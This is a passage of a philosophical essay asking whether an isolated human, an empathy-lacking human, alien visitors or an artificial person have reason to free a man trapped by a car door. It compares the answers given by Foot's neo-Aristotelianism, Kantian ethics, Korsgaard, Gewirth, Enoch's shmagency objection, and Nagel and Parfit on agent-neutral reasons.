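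Hlobil and Nieswandt reply that Foot never claimed that we ought to be good human beings, in the sense of "ought" that we use in deciding what to do. Like Schroeder in his example of the red light, they separate a reason from what explains why it is a reason. If a woman helped someone get a job, her help is his reason to thank her. Foot would explain why it is a reason by appeal to human needs, but this explanation need not be a second reason to thank her. In the same way, the man's pain is enough to settle that the passer-by should open the door, whether or not the passer-by also aims to be a good specimen of humanity.

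They argue that if every reason needed another reason behind it, the demand for reasons would never end. Someone who draws a correct conclusion in mathematics is justified in believing it even if she cannot prove that her inference is valid. Likewise, people learn from their upbringing what counts as a good reason for acting, and most never need a theory of why it does.

This is a good answer to someone who accepts that the man's pain is a reason and then asks why he should be a good human being. The wolf may have a deeper doubt, about whether the pack's need gives it any reason at all. Hlobil and Nieswandt answer this with Foot's account of what a reason is. Roughly, a fact is a reason for someone to act if moving from that fact to the action is a non-defective exercise of practical reason, and human nature determines what is defective. A follower of Williams would replace "non-defective"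 with "sound, given the agent's existing motivations". The distinction between reasons and their explanations does not settle which explanation is correct.

On Foot's account, the same fact could be a reason for a human and not for a rational being of another species, even if both understood it perfectly. Hlobil and Nieswandt imagine that a species much like ours, which they call human*, had evolved instead of us. The standard for its practical reasoning might have been different. They do not think this weakens our own reasons, because each of us is essentially human and could not have been subject to the other standard.

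### Mutants

In what he calls the membership objection, Woodcock asks exactly whom the human standard binds. He describes three cases and argues that neo-Aristotelians cannot deal with all of them at once.

His first case is the mutant. Every trait that is now typical of a species was once rare, so some early human must have had a greater capacity for sympathy than was typical of the species then. If we judge that individual by the life form of the time, we have to call this greater sympathy a defect, even though we would call it a virtue in the individual's descendants.

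Neo-Aristotelians could accept this result, and Woodcock notes that Foot seems to have tied her judgments to particular stages of a species' evolution. But he thinks they have a better answer. We bring some conception of how a creature lives to our observations and revise it as we learn more, rather than deriving its life form from facts about a population alone. An emu's small wings look like a defect if we think of it as a bird that flies, but like a sensible use of limited resources once we think of it as flightless. The first sympathetic human being can similarly count as an early example of something good. Woodcock thinks the drawback of this answer is that it makes us partly responsible for the content of the standard.

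### Aliens

The second case is about beings like our visitors. Foot's norms describe human life, so they do not apply directly to a Martian, even one that reasons much as we do. It would be strange if a theory that gives practical reason such a large role had no implications for justice or honesty among Martians.

A neo-Aristotelian could say that the same norms apply to every creature that reasons about what to do. The Martian would then have the same reasons we do, but they would come from its rationality rather than its nature. Human nature would no longer explain our own reasons either. Kantian ethics derives moral requirements from rational agency, and Woodcock thinks Foot's theory would become Kantian ethics with a "dispensable taxonomic backstory".

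The alternative is that each species has its own norms of practical reason. This keeps the theory distinct, and Woodcock reports that its defenders, including Foot and Hursthouse, often call it species-relative. He adds that the norms of different species may well overlap. If Martians survive by coordinating with one another as we do, they probably need something like honesty and beneficence too. But some species might live so differently that they shared no norms with us, and some might be as vicious as the creature H. R. Giger designed for the film *Alien*.

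Woodcock accepts this second answer, because the possibility of overlap is enough to show that the theory has implications for rational aliens. But overlap need not give a Martian a reason to help a human being. Suppose that Martians cannot live without one another's help. By Foot's reasoning, a Martian that sees no reason to help another Martian in need is defective. It does not follow that Martians need to help human beings, who played no part in their lives until they landed. Wolves, similarly, need to cooperate with their pack but not with deer. Human and Martian norms could be exactly parallel, each favouring help for one's own kind, and a Martian passer-by would still have no reason to lift the handle.

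Foot's defenders could reply that concern for others is not so selective. Perhaps people who can ignore an injured dog find it easier to ignore an injured child, so human beings need to respond to suffering wherever they find it. The same might be true of Martians, but that would depend on how Martians live, and we could not assume it before we knew them.

### The Great Red Dragon

Woodcock's third case is Francis Dolarhyde, the murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon* (1981). Dolarhyde believes he is turning into a dragon from a painting by William Blake and is no longer a man. He thinks his victims matter no more than slugs and owe him awe. If each species has its own norms, killing human beings might be normal for red dragons, as killing hyenas is for lions.

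Woodcock argues that neo-Aristotelians no longer have grounds for the obvious reply that Dolarhyde is a deluded human being. They answered the mutant case by denying that biology decides the standard, so they cannot appeal to his genes and anatomy. If they say that his rationality is enough to bind him, they have given the Kantian answer. If human beings work out their life form partly by interpreting themselves, it is unclear what prevents Dolarhyde from interpreting himself as something other than human. A habitual liar might similarly decide that she belongs to a species of "shmumans", for whom convenient deception is normal.

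The objection therefore leaves neo-Aristotelians with three options, each of which has a problem. If biology sets the standard, the first sympathetic human being counts as defective. If rational agency sets it, human nature is irrelevant. If self-interpretation sets it, murderers and liars seem free to choose their own norms.

Woodcock expects Foot's supporters to answer that observation limits what anyone can truly say about a life form. Daniel Groll and Micah Lott, who defend Foot's approach, insist that we learn about bobcats by doing fieldwork. We also rely on trained biologists to describe the life of the alpine pika, and Dolarhyde has no special competence to say what kind of creature he is. Another option is to treat the norms as binding only on people who identify with the human species. Woodcock thinks most of Foot's supporters would find this unsatisfactory, because Foot wanted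 to be able to tell a Nazi that he was wrong, and a Nazi could escape such norms by describing himself differently.

The appeal to observation is stronger than Woodcock allows. A neo-Aristotelian can use ordinary biology, including the fact that Dolarhyde has human parents, to establish what kind of living thing he is, and still deny that biology alone establishes what is good for that kind. She can then condemn Dolarhyde without defining virtue by statistics. The inside knowledge that Moosavi describes would not help Dolarhyde either. When he thinks of "the life form I bear", he is thinking of whatever kind he belongs to, even if he is wrong about which kind that is.

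Mutants are still a difficulty when one species is splitting from another, because ancestry then no longer settles which kind an individual belongs to. Suppose that one family has lost all capacity for sympathy, does well without it, and will eventually give rise to a separate species. On Foot's theory, the first members of this family have a reason to help the man at the car, but their distant descendants may have none, and it is hard to say who would be the last to have it.

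### A person that is not alive

Woodcock's aliens have a nature of their own, but an artificial person might not, if someone had built it and it did not grow, feed or reproduce. Foot attributes natural goodness only to living things, so we would have no life form against which to judge this person's will. Even if the person weighed evidence and made plans as well as we do, we could not use Foot's theory to work out what it had reason to do.

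The makers of an artificial person would presumably have had some purpose in mind. Hlobil and Nieswandt quote Foot's remark that living things can also have a "secondary goodness", as when we call a horse good because it carries us as we want it to. A machine for freeing people from car doors would be good in a similar way if it opened the doors, but so is a land mine if it explodes. Our wanting something from an artificial person does not by itself give that person a reason to provide it.

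One could instead extend the idea of a life form to anything that maintains itself in a characteristic way. An artificial person would then have needs, perhaps for electricity and repairs, and might depend on others of its kind as we depend on one another. The reasons that it and a human being had to respect each other would depend on what each was like. If their natures were so different that they could not live peacefully in the same place, they might have no such reasons. We tend to assume, by contrast, that they would have the same reasons for mutual respect as two human beings have.

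### Natural law and perfectionism

Thomas Aquinas's theory of natural law also starts from human nature but connects it with reasons differently. Gorevan (2009), in *Philippa Foot's 'Natural Goodness'*, describes how Foot found Aquinas a powerful resource for defending objectivity in ethics. Aquinas thought that human beings are naturally inclined towards goods such as life, knowledge and society, and that practical reason recognises these as things to pursue. He also thought that God's law governs everything and that rational creatures share in it through their understanding, a part of his theory that Foot, an atheist, left out. On this view, a visitor that could reason would be under the same lawgiver as we are, even if its nature directed it towards different goods.

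Perfectionists hold that the best human life is one that develops the capacities characteristic of human beings. The simplest version would give each person a reason to develop his own capacities, but would explain little about why he should help others. In *Perfectionism* (1993), the Canadian philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that everyone should promote the perfection of all human beings. His theory uses human nature only to determine what is worth promoting, so the helper need not be human, just as a vet need not belong to her patient's species.

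### Judging each being by its own kind

On Foot's theory, the human raised in isolation has a reason to open the door because he still belongs to the human life form, just as a bobcat raised alone is still a bobcat and should have four legs. He might not recognise this reason, since nobody has taught him what counts as a good one, but his sympathy will probably help him to do so.

The human without empathy has the same reason. Foot discussed a "cool calculating man" who cares nothing for morality, now or in the future. She admitted that "irrational" may not be quite the right word for him, but she thought him defective because he fails to recognise and act on a reason he has. Many people wanted to say this about the cruel husband, but Williams's view did not allow it.

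The sympathetic visitor differs from the isolated human only in its nature, and the theory can treat them differently. If members of its species live by caring for any creature near them, the visitor has a reason to help. But if they normally live alone, and this visitor's sympathy is an abnormality that does nothing for their way of life, then its sympathy does not show that it has a reason, and might even be a defect, like a drab tail on a peacock. Yet few people would want to tell the visitor that it was wrong to see the man's pain as a reason to help.

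The last visitor's indifference does not settle what reasons it has either. If its species normally cares about any creature in pain, this visitor is defective and has a reason it does not recognise. If its species is normally indifferent to other species and is not harmed by that indifference, the visitor has no reason to stop and is not defective. We would have to find out how its species lives to know which is the case.

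## Reasons that bind any rational agent

Unlike Foot, Kant thought that moral reasons cannot depend on what any species is like. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argues that the command not to lie binds all rational beings, not only humans. A moral law must hold with absolute necessity, and he thinks no facts about human nature or circumstances could give it that. He concludes that its source must be reason itself, which a visitor from another planet may have as fully as we do. Woodcock thought that Foot's followers would end up with this view if they extended her norms to Martians.

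According to Deligiorgi, Kant set human nature aside because facts about it don't settle what authority duty has over us, not because he disliked its messiness. People usually know what their duty is, but they begin to question its authority when they badly want to do something else. Like McDowell's wolf, they could accept every fact about their species and still question that authority.

### The law of a free will

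Kant calls the principle on which a person acts a maxim. His test for maxims, the categorical imperative, is that we should act only on a maxim that we can at the same time will to become a universal law. Suppose a man who needs money plans to borrow it by making a promise to repay that he knows he will never keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the man is relying on a practice that could not exist if his maxim were a universal law.

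Kant argues that this test applies to every free will. A free will does not simply obey anything outside itself, and Kant counts even the agent's own desires as outside it. But a will that followed no principle would act for no reason, so it must give itself a law. Since nothing outside the will can determine the law's content, the only remaining requirement is that it be a law, and Kant thinks the categorical imperative requires exactly this.

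In *The Sources of Normativity* (2024), the text of her 1992 lectures, Christine Korsgaard accepts this argument but points out that it does not settle whom the law must cover. Someone who acts on each desire as it arises follows a law of a sort, treating the desire of the moment as a reason. An egoist's law covers the interests of his whole life. Only a law that all rational beings could agree to act on together would be the moral law.

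The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* finds a similar gap and adds that Kant was dissatisfied with his argument because it did not prove that we really are free. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) he reversed the order, calling it a "fact of reason" that the moral law binds us and inferring from this that we are free. That may satisfy people who already feel bound by the law, but Kant would have no further argument to offer a visitor that denied being under any such law.

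### A policy of never helping

One of Kant's examples comes close to the passer-by at the car. A man for whom life is going well sees other people struggling and thinks, "What has it to do with me?" He will not take anything from them, but he does not want to help them either. Kant admits that the human race could survive if this were a universal law. It might even do better than it does now, when people chatter about sympathy and cheat one another whenever they can. So there is no contradiction in imagining a world where nobody helps. Kant claims instead that the man cannot will such a world:

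1. The man has ends, and a rational being that wills an end also wills whatever means to it are indispensable and within its power.
2. He may at some time need other people's help to achieve his ends.
3. In a world where nobody ever helped, he could not get it.
4. So he cannot consistently will both his ends and such a world.

Kant thinks this man has to consider whether he could will that everyone act as he does, whatever they actually do. Kant is not predicting that people will refuse to help the man because he refused to help them, since they may never find out that he did.

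Even so, the argument can look like a calculation of self-interest. Suppose a rich and healthy man would lose 500 over his lifetime by helping others, and has a 1 per cent chance of needing a rescue worth 10,000 to him. The expected benefit of living among helpful people is 100, so he would prefer a world without help. If the chance were 10 per cent, the expected benefit would be 1,000 and he would prefer a world with help. If the duty to help depended on such odds, it would hardly be a law for all rational beings.

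The American philosopher Barbara Herman answers this difficulty in *Mutual Aid and Respect for Persons* (1984) by arguing that the odds do not matter. A person must keep certain ends to remain an agent, and no human being can be sure of always achieving those ends alone. If the rich man willed a world without help, he would be giving up something he might need for one of those ends, which is irrational even if he will probably never need it.

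He might try to avoid the problem by resolving to drop any end he cannot achieve by himself. He could drop the end of climbing a mountain, but if he is drowning, he cannot drop the end of staying alive and still pursue his other ends. *Herman on Mutual Aid (II)* (2012) examines how Kant can appeal to people's "true needs" after excluding everything empirical from the foundations of ethics. Herman understands true needs as whatever a being must have to go on setting and pursuing ends. We learn from experience that human beings need air and working hands, but the argument applies to any rational being with needs of this kind.

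A visitor that merely expects never to need help is therefore in the same position as the rich man. If it could be injured or trapped, it cannot will a world in which nobody helps, however unlikely an accident is.

Kant's test is harder to apply to a visitor that could need help from its own species but never from ours. The visitor cannot will that nobody ever help anybody, but it might have the narrower maxim of helping only members of its own species. It could apparently will that every rational being do the same, since it would lose no help that it could ever need. A human who helped only the rich would have to consider that he might become poor, but the visitor will never become human. A Kantian could rightly object that a trapped being's species has nothing to do with its need for rescue, but this objection presupposes what is relevant to helping, which Kant's test was supposed to establish.

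Finally, a visitor might be so self-sufficient that it could never need help. For this visitor, the second step of Kant's argument is false. An editor's note to the *Groundwork* suggests that the duty to help reaches all rational beings because we can assume they all pursue their own happiness and want whatever help this requires. But this visitor can pursue its happiness without help. Herman's argument explains why dependent beings should help one another, but it gives this visitor no reason to lift the handle.

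### Humanity as an end

Kant has another formulation of the categorical imperative that does not mention the agent's needs. It requires us always to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, as an end and never merely as a means. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a taxi passenger uses the driver as a means of transport, just as a rider uses a horse, but the passenger must treat the driver in a way the driver could rationally agree to, for instance by paying the agreed price.

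As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Kant thinks that treating people's humanity as an end involves furthering the ends they have set themselves, as well as not mistreating them. Someone who walks past the car isn't using the man, but is also doing nothing to further his ends, the most urgent of which is surely to free his hand. An invulnerable visitor could help him with this, even though he could never do the same for the visitor. The duty leaves some latitude about how much help to give and when, but that is a poor reason to refuse when helping only requires lifting a handle.

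Kant's reason for helping differs from the simple thought that the man's pain is bad. Kant denies that happiness is good without qualification, and says that an impartial spectator could take no satisfaction in the uninterrupted happiness of someone without a trace of good will. On his view, there is still a reason to help the man if he turns out to be a murderer, because people cannot lose their humanity through their misdeeds, and so even a murderer remains an end in himself.

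If every rational being must treat humanity in this way, the invulnerable visitor has a reason to open the door. But in the *Groundwork*, Kant calls the absolute worth of humanity a postulate and does not argue for it until the last chapter, where he argues from freedom. Many philosophers find that argument unconvincing, so Korsgaard and others have looked for one that starts from something no agent can deny.

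### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard begins with what happens when we reflect. A dog that wants food goes to get it, but a person can notice the desire, step back from it and ask whether it is really a reason to eat. Korsgaard thinks this leads by stages to a duty to respect everyone:

1. A reflective being can question any desire, so it can act on one only by treating it as a reason.
2. It decides what to treat as a reason in the light of a practical identity, which is a description under which it values itself.
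3. It needs practical identities because it is a reflective being. So it cannot value any of them without valuing its own nature as such a being, which Korsgaard calls its humanity.
4. Reasons are public, which means that the reasons of one such being can also be reasons for others.
5. So it must value the humanity of others as well as its own.

It is hard to deny that the first premise applies to our visitors, because by definition they can act on reasons. According to Korsgaard, even someone who follows every passing whim treats each whim as a reason. She requires only that we could have asked ourselves whether we had a reason, so she can accept a critic's point that we often act without asking, as when we catch a falling cup.

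Most people have many practical identities. Someone may be a woman, a friend, a Catholic and a psychiatrist, and as a psychiatrist she has a reason not to reveal her patients' secrets. If an identity matters enough to her, she could not live with herself after betraying it. Korsgaard thinks our strongest obligations come from identities that matter this much.

The second premise may direct attention to the wrong person. When a kind passer-by opens the car door, he is thinking about the man's hand, not about what sort of person he himself is. Korsgaard could reply that his identity only explains why the man's plight is a reason for him, as Schroeder said about desires. But somebody might value being kind only because he already thinks other people's suffering matters. In that case his identity depends on the reason and cannot be its source.

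Practical identities can also be vicious. G. A. Cohen, commenting on Korsgaard's lectures, objected that a Mafioso who lives by a code of honour has a practical identity, and so would be obliged to do terrible things. Harman's killer could say the same about his loyalty to Murder, Incorporated. Korsgaard accepts that such a man is in a sense bound by his code, but she thinks that if he keeps reflecting on why it matters, he will discover a deeper obligation to give it up. Whether he must discover this depends on the third premise.

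Korsgaard supports that premise with the example of a communitarian who argues that people need ties to families and traditions. This need is common to human beings in general, and he thinks it matters whether they meet it. So he no longer relies only on his own particular ties, but also values himself as an animal that needs a community. If we ask why it matters whether we live up to any of our identities, we find that we need them to have reasons at all. We must then either value ourselves as beings with this need or conclude that nothing matters, and a reflective being that really believed nothing mattered could not act.

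Korsgaard regards this as a new version of an argument by Kant, which holds that we think the things we choose are important because they are important to us, so we must think we are important ourselves. The inference is doubtful. A dog show judge can make a dog best in show without being best in show, and a being could likewise make things valuable by choosing them without being valuable itself. Korsgaard can answer that the being must at least treat its own choices as having authority. This seems right, but treating oneself as an authority falls short of treating oneself as an end that others should help and protect.

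The visitor with the river chart might also think that knowledge of rivers is worth having whether or not anyone wants it, and so deny that the value of its work comes from the visitor itself. This belief may be mistaken, but the visitor can act on it without ever deciding that its own nature is valuable. Korsgaard has to refute this belief before she can say that every reflective being must value its humanity.

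### From one's own humanity to someone else's

Even if the visitor values its own humanity, in Korsgaard's sense of the word, consistency does not require it to value the man's humanity too. Korsgaard attributes arguments that it does to Nagel and the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, and she does not think they work as they stand. Consistency only requires the visitor to admit that the man's humanity matters to him just as its own matters to it. Similarly, two chess players can each admit that the other has a reason to win without having a reason to help the other do so.

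Korsgaard adds that even if consistency could take us further, it would give the visitor the wrong kind of obligation. The visitor would owe it only to itself, and not to the man, to treat him as its values required. So she tries to show that reasons were never private.

Korsgaard supports this with Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. In his example, someone has a sensation that he cannot describe to anybody else and decides to call it "S". If the only test of whether he is having S again is that he feels like saying "S", he can never be wrong. But a word has a meaning only if people can use it wrongly, so "S" means nothing. Korsgaard thinks that reasons are similar. A person who does not act on a reason may be making a mistake, so any reason that binds him must be one he could in principle communicate to others and use to bind them too.

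Korsgaard thinks we can see people sharing reasons in ordinary conversation. If someone calls your name in the street, you can walk on, but you will be ignoring them, and you will probably feel that you should offer an excuse. When a student asks to see a teacher who has to finish a letter, they settle on three o'clock the next day. Korsgaard finds it natural to say that they reasoned together and reached a single decision. If reasons were private, each would have had to consult his own interests alone and then announce the result.

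But Korsgaard needs reasons to be public in the sense that everyone who understands a reason also has it. Wittgenstein's argument, if it succeeds, shows only that others must be able to understand a reason, which an egoist can accept. The chess players can explain their reasons to each other without sharing them. As for the caller in the street, Korsgaard imagines the egoist replying that human beings simply find it hard to resist one another's demands. This would be a fact about human psychology, so it would not apply to the last visitor, who lacks that psychology.

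Korsgaard answers the egoist with an example developed from Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). A stranger is tormenting you and you ask, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The stranger realises that he would resent it as well as dislike it, because he would think that his tormentor had an obligation to stop. He would think this because he is a person, not because he is anyone special. You are a person too, so he has an obligation to stop tormenting you.

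This is a powerful argument against a human tormentor, because he probably does resent being hurt. It may not work on the last visitor. If the visitor's own hand were stuck in a door, it might want someone to free it without thinking that anybody ought to, much as we want the rain to stop. It would then have no view about what others owe it, so it could deny owing the man anything without contradicting itself.

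Korsgaard considers someone who replies, "But then I am me, after all." She thinks nobody can escape this way, because to hear another person's words as words is already to recognise him as someone. The visitor can grant this. To understand the man's shout, it has to see him as having his own purposes, just as a chess player has to see her opponent. But it has not yet granted that being someone gives him any claim on its help.

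### Gewirth on what every agent needs

Gewirth relies more heavily on consistency. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he tries to derive rights from what agents must think when they act. He uses "well-being" in a narrower sense than usual, for the conditions an agent needs in order to act successfully, such as health and physical integrity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the agent's thoughts in roughly these steps:

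1. "My freedom and well-being are necessary goods."
2. "I must have freedom and well-being."
3. "Other people should not interfere with my having them."
4. "I have rights to freedom and well-being."
5. "All agents have rights to freedom and well-being."

The first step applies to an agent whatever his aims. A burglar thinks robbing a house is worth doing, and he needs freedom and well-being to do that or almost anything else. Gewirth calls his claim at the fourth step prudential because he is still protecting only his own interests. It becomes moral at the fifth step, when he recognises that he made it simply because he is an agent with purposes, and that others are agents too.

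An agent might try to block the last step by claiming his rights on a narrower ground. Notes for an ethics course at Pomona College (2021) give the example of someone who says he has rights only because he is an American. This implies that he would have no rights if he were not an American, even though he would need freedom and well-being just as much. Gewirth would give the same answer to a visitor that claimed rights only for its own species.

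If the argument succeeds, agents must not take away one another's freedom and well-being, and they must help someone who cannot manage alone when they can do so without a comparable loss to themselves. An injured hand reduces a man's ability to act, and lifting the handle takes the visitor almost no effort, so the visitor would have to accept that it should open the door.

Many critics think the argument goes wrong between the second step and the third. A goalkeeper needs the ball to stay out of the net to achieve her purpose, but she does not conclude that the striker has a reason not to shoot. Similarly, the burglar needs to stay out of prison, but he can regard the police as an obstacle without thinking that they should leave him alone.

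Gewirth replies that an agent who denied having these rights would contradict himself, because he would have to think it acceptable for others to deprive him of what he must have. But the goalkeeper does not find it acceptable to let in a goal, and will do everything she can to prevent it, yet she has no complaint against the striker.

The dispute depends on what "should" means in the third step. If the agent means only that interference would be bad for his plans, he is right, but he has not said that anyone else has a reason not to interfere. Generalising this to all agents shows only that interference would be bad for everybody's plans. If he means that other people have a reason not to interfere, generalising would give everyone a reason not to interfere with others, but his need alone does not establish that they have this reason. Gewirth points out in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any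 Moral Rights?* that the rights become moral only through the later step of generalising, so he cannot assume at the third step that other people have reason to care about the agent's needs.

Gewirth's defenders know that many people remain unconvinced. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) argues that a prudent agent has to identify with the role of an agent in general, not just with his own particular purposes, and that doing so gives him a ground for claiming the same rights for everyone. But the visitor may know that it needs what all agents need and still care only about itself.

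In *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, Beyleveld (2011) acknowledges "widespread scepticism" about Gewirth's main claim and argues for a more modest one: anyone who accepts the first of Gewirth's three stages, and who also believes that human beings are equal in dignity and rights, must interpret human rights as Gewirth's principle requires. This could matter a good deal in a dispute between governments that have signed a declaration of human rights. But the visitor has signed no such declaration, and we are still trying to find out whether it has any reason to regard us as its equals.

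### Why be an agent?

Constitutivism is the view that some norms bind every agent because acting at all commits one to them. Korsgaard and Gewirth are both constitutivists. They hope that nobody can reject these norms, since trying to reject them is itself an action.

David Enoch argues in *Agency, shmagency* (2006) that this strategy cannot explain why the norms matter. Even if Korsgaard proves that nobody counts as an agent without valuing humanity, someone could reply that he is happy to be a "shmagent", a being like an agent but lacking whatever Korsgaard has shown to be essential to agency. Similarly, the rules of chess determine how a bishop moves, but they don't give us a reason to play chess rather than a slightly different game. If we need a further reason to be agents rather than shmagents, the nature of agency cannot be the source of all our reasons.

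Constitutivists usually reply that we can give up chess but not agency. A person who asks whether he has a reason to be an agent is already acting as one, because he is looking for reasons and deciding what to do. Enoch can answer that being unable to stop doing something does not by itself give us a reason to do it well. A prisoner whose guards force him to play chess all day may have no reason to try to win.

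*Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that Enoch's question is irrelevant because the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent. This argument has some force, since a man may have had no reason to become a father but, once he is one, has reasons to look after his child. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) holds that philosophers have overestimated the objection and that both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norm comes from.

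Even if these replies succeed, constitutivists still have to show that indifference to other people's suffering conflicts with the norms of agency. The last visitor clearly acts, since it chooses rivers to chart and works out how to reach them. Korsgaard can accept this, because a thing can fail a standard set by its own nature and still be that kind of thing. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, but a bad one, since a house is meant to give shelter. She could say that the visitor's callous acts are also actions, but defective ones.

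But we know what houses are for, and it is much less clear that respecting other rational beings is part of what actions are for. If agency requires only choosing ends and taking the means to them, the visitor cannot avoid being an agent, but it can fully meet that requirement while ignoring the man. If agency also requires valuing the man's humanity, perhaps the visitor is a shmagent. It could finish its chart just as well, and Enoch could again ask what reason it has to be an agent.

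### Humanity and human beings

Korsgaard explains in *Fellow Creatures* that Kant identifies our humanity with our rational nature. He does not use the word to mean the human species. A non-human visitor that reasons as we do therefore has humanity in this sense, and we must treat it as an end. Kant gives equal standing to rational beings from anywhere, so he does not favour our species.

The same feature of his theory also causes trouble in the case of some human beings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kant bases people's standing on whether they have certain moral capacities, not on how well they use them, so sleeping people, young children and virtually everyone with Down syndrome have it. But he seems to imply that infants born without most of the brain, and people in a persistent vegetative state, are not ends in themselves. Suppose the person with the trapped hand could feel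 pain but had never been able to choose any end. Most of us would think that a passer-by had just as strong a reason to open the door.

Some Kantians accept that such people lack this standing and look for other reasons to treat them well. Cruelty to them might make us crueller to others, or hurt their families. These seem to be the wrong reasons, since we want to help the trapped person because of that person's own pain. Other Kantians argue that, on Kant's theories of biology and psychology, all human beings have the necessary capacities, even those who can never use them. They would have to show that this is true even of an infant without most of its brain.

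Korsgaard prefers to widen the argument. When we reflect on ourselves, she says, we find that we are animals as well as rational beings, and that we could value nothing without valuing our animal nature. An animal's cry, like a person's words, is more than mere noise and can obligate us in the same way. In her view, pain is an animal's perception of a reason to change its condition, such as a threat to its body, and is not itself a reason. The trapped person has such a reason even if he has never been able to think about it.

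This is a more attractive result, but it again depends on the claim that understanding another being's reason gives us that reason too. A hunter may understand very well that a deer has a reason to run away. If Korsgaard could show that the deer's reason is also a reason for the hunter, she could explain why the suffering of the deer, or of anyone else, matters without requiring them to be rational.

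Rationality would still determine who can have moral duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Kant requires more of a competent moral person than skill at logic or at finding means to ends. Such a person must also regard itself as free to choose and as bound by standards set by its own reason. This applies equally to human beings, aliens and artificial agents. It might be very hard to tell whether a being quite unlike us thought of itself in this way or was only imitating those who do. So even a committed Kantian could not conclude from the last visitor's intelligence alone that it had moral duties.

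### The four beings as rational agents

Kant would treat the human raised in isolation like anyone else. Such a person could be hurt and need rescue, so he cannot will a world in which nobody helps. Korsgaard's examples fit him less well, because he has no language and would not understand the question "How would you like it?" But he could hear the man cry out, and Korsgaard thinks a cry is enough.

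If any of these arguments succeeds, the human without empathy has a reason to open the door, since none of them requires him to feel anything for the man. He also understands the question. If he resents it when people ignore his own injuries, he already believes that someone in trouble has a claim on others, so he cannot consistently deny that the man has one. This argument does not work if he has never felt resentment or thought that anyone owed him anything.

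The sympathetic visitor will open the door anyway. Kant thought that helping purely from sympathy deserves praise but has no moral worth, because the help would stop if the feeling went away. Many readers find this harsh. On his view, though, the visitor would still have a reason to help on a day when it felt no sympathy.

If Kant is right about humanity and the last visitor is a rational being in his sense, it would have the same reason to help as the others, regardless of its indifference or origin. Kant's argument against never helping, taken alone, gives the visitor a reason only if it could need help itself, and perhaps only if it could need help from beings outside its own species. Korsgaard wanted to show that the visitor must value the man's humanity, and Gewirth that it must respect his rights, whatever it needs. But it can leave the door shut and still value its own nature and defend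 its own freedom without contradicting itself.

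## Well-being as a reason for anyone who can affect it

Korsgaard and Gewirth tried to show that a visitor who ignores the man at the car contradicts itself. Nagel doesn't think a visitor has to contradict itself to be wrong. Hume said it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Nagel grants that someone with this preference may be consistent and have no false expectations, but still thinks the preference is objectively wrong. A visitor who sees no reason in the man's agony to open the door could be wrong in the same way.

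According to this view, agony gives other people a reason to relieve it, and the reason needs no further foundation in shared practices, sympathy, human nature or the structure of agency. The argument has four steps:

1. The man's agony is bad for him.
2. It gives him a reason to end it, whatever he desires.
3. Nothing in this reason depends on whose agony it is.
4. So anyone who can end the agony has some reason to do so.

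Hardly anyone denies that agony is bad for the person who suffers it. The conclusion is also fairly modest, because a visitor could have this reason without owing the man anything, and other reasons could outweigh it. Most of the disagreement is about the sufferer's own reason and whether other people share it.

### Sidgwick, Nagel and Parfit

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, looked for "real ethical axioms" that were self-evident. One is that, from "the point of view of the Universe", no individual's good matters more than any other's, unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other. Another is that a rational being should aim at good generally and not only at some part of it. Together they imply that the passer-by should give the man's good as much weight as his own.

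Nagel's version requires less. He imagines a patient in hospital with severe burns. The patient says he understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why the groaning man in the next bed has a reason to take one too. But he asks how the other man's pain could give him any reason to want that man to have a painkiller. Nagel calls this question crazy, because the other man's pain is just as awful as the patient's own, and its awfulness gives the patient a reason to want it relieved.

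Nagel thinks people may also have reasons that are not agent-neutral, which come from their own projects and commitments. But if an injured person has the only dose of painkiller and an injured stranger is in much worse pain, the person with the dose has a reason to give it away.

According to The New York Review of Books, Parfit thought it an objective truth that suffering is bad and that no one could ever deserve to suffer. So the passer-by would still have a reason to open the door if the man had trapped his hand while stealing the car.

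### The sufferer's own reason

A subjectivist, who traces reasons to desires, can agree that the man has a reason to free his hand, because he desperately wants the pain to stop. But if his reason comes from this desire, a visitor who doesn't share the desire may not have the reason. This is why Nagel and Parfit need the words "whatever he desires". Nagel thinks the badness of pain explains why people want it to stop, not the other way around.

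Parfit defends this claim with what he calls the Agony Argument. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, gives its two premises, that we have reasons now to avoid future agony and that subjectivism can't account for them. Sobel, a critic of Parfit, accepts the first premise and criticizes the second. A subjectivist might say, for example, that our future desires can give us reasons now. Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays would then have a reason to avoid an agonizing operation on a Tuesday, because he will want to escape the agony when the day comes.

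Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that pain itself involves a kind of valuing. She suggests that a sensation is a pain only if the creature feeling it takes it, without reflection, to count in favour of doing whatever would stop it. A bear can respond to a sensation in this way without having the concept of a reason.

Some philosophers will reject this definition, so Street also considers what would follow if pain did not have to involve any such reaction. Suppose a patient with a broken leg takes a drug that makes him enjoy the sensation in his leg. He still has good reasons to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk. But it is hard to believe that the sensation itself gives him a reason to get rid of it. If a sensation gives him such a reason only when he minds it, its badness depends on his attitude after all.

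Something close to the first part of this example has happened. In 1948, two American doctors reported on ten dying patients who had undergone brain surgery for severe pain. The patients said they noticed some pain when they thought about it but were indifferent to it. The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *Pain for Ethicists* mentions many published cases of patients who report pain they don't find unpleasant.

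Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, accepts that pain might be bad only when the sufferer dislikes it, but argues that what makes it bad could still be how it feels. Similarly, a match lights only if there is oxygen, but we would normally say that striking it lit it. Kahane's view seems a possible explanation of the patients' indifference, though the cases alone do not show whether it is better than Street's.

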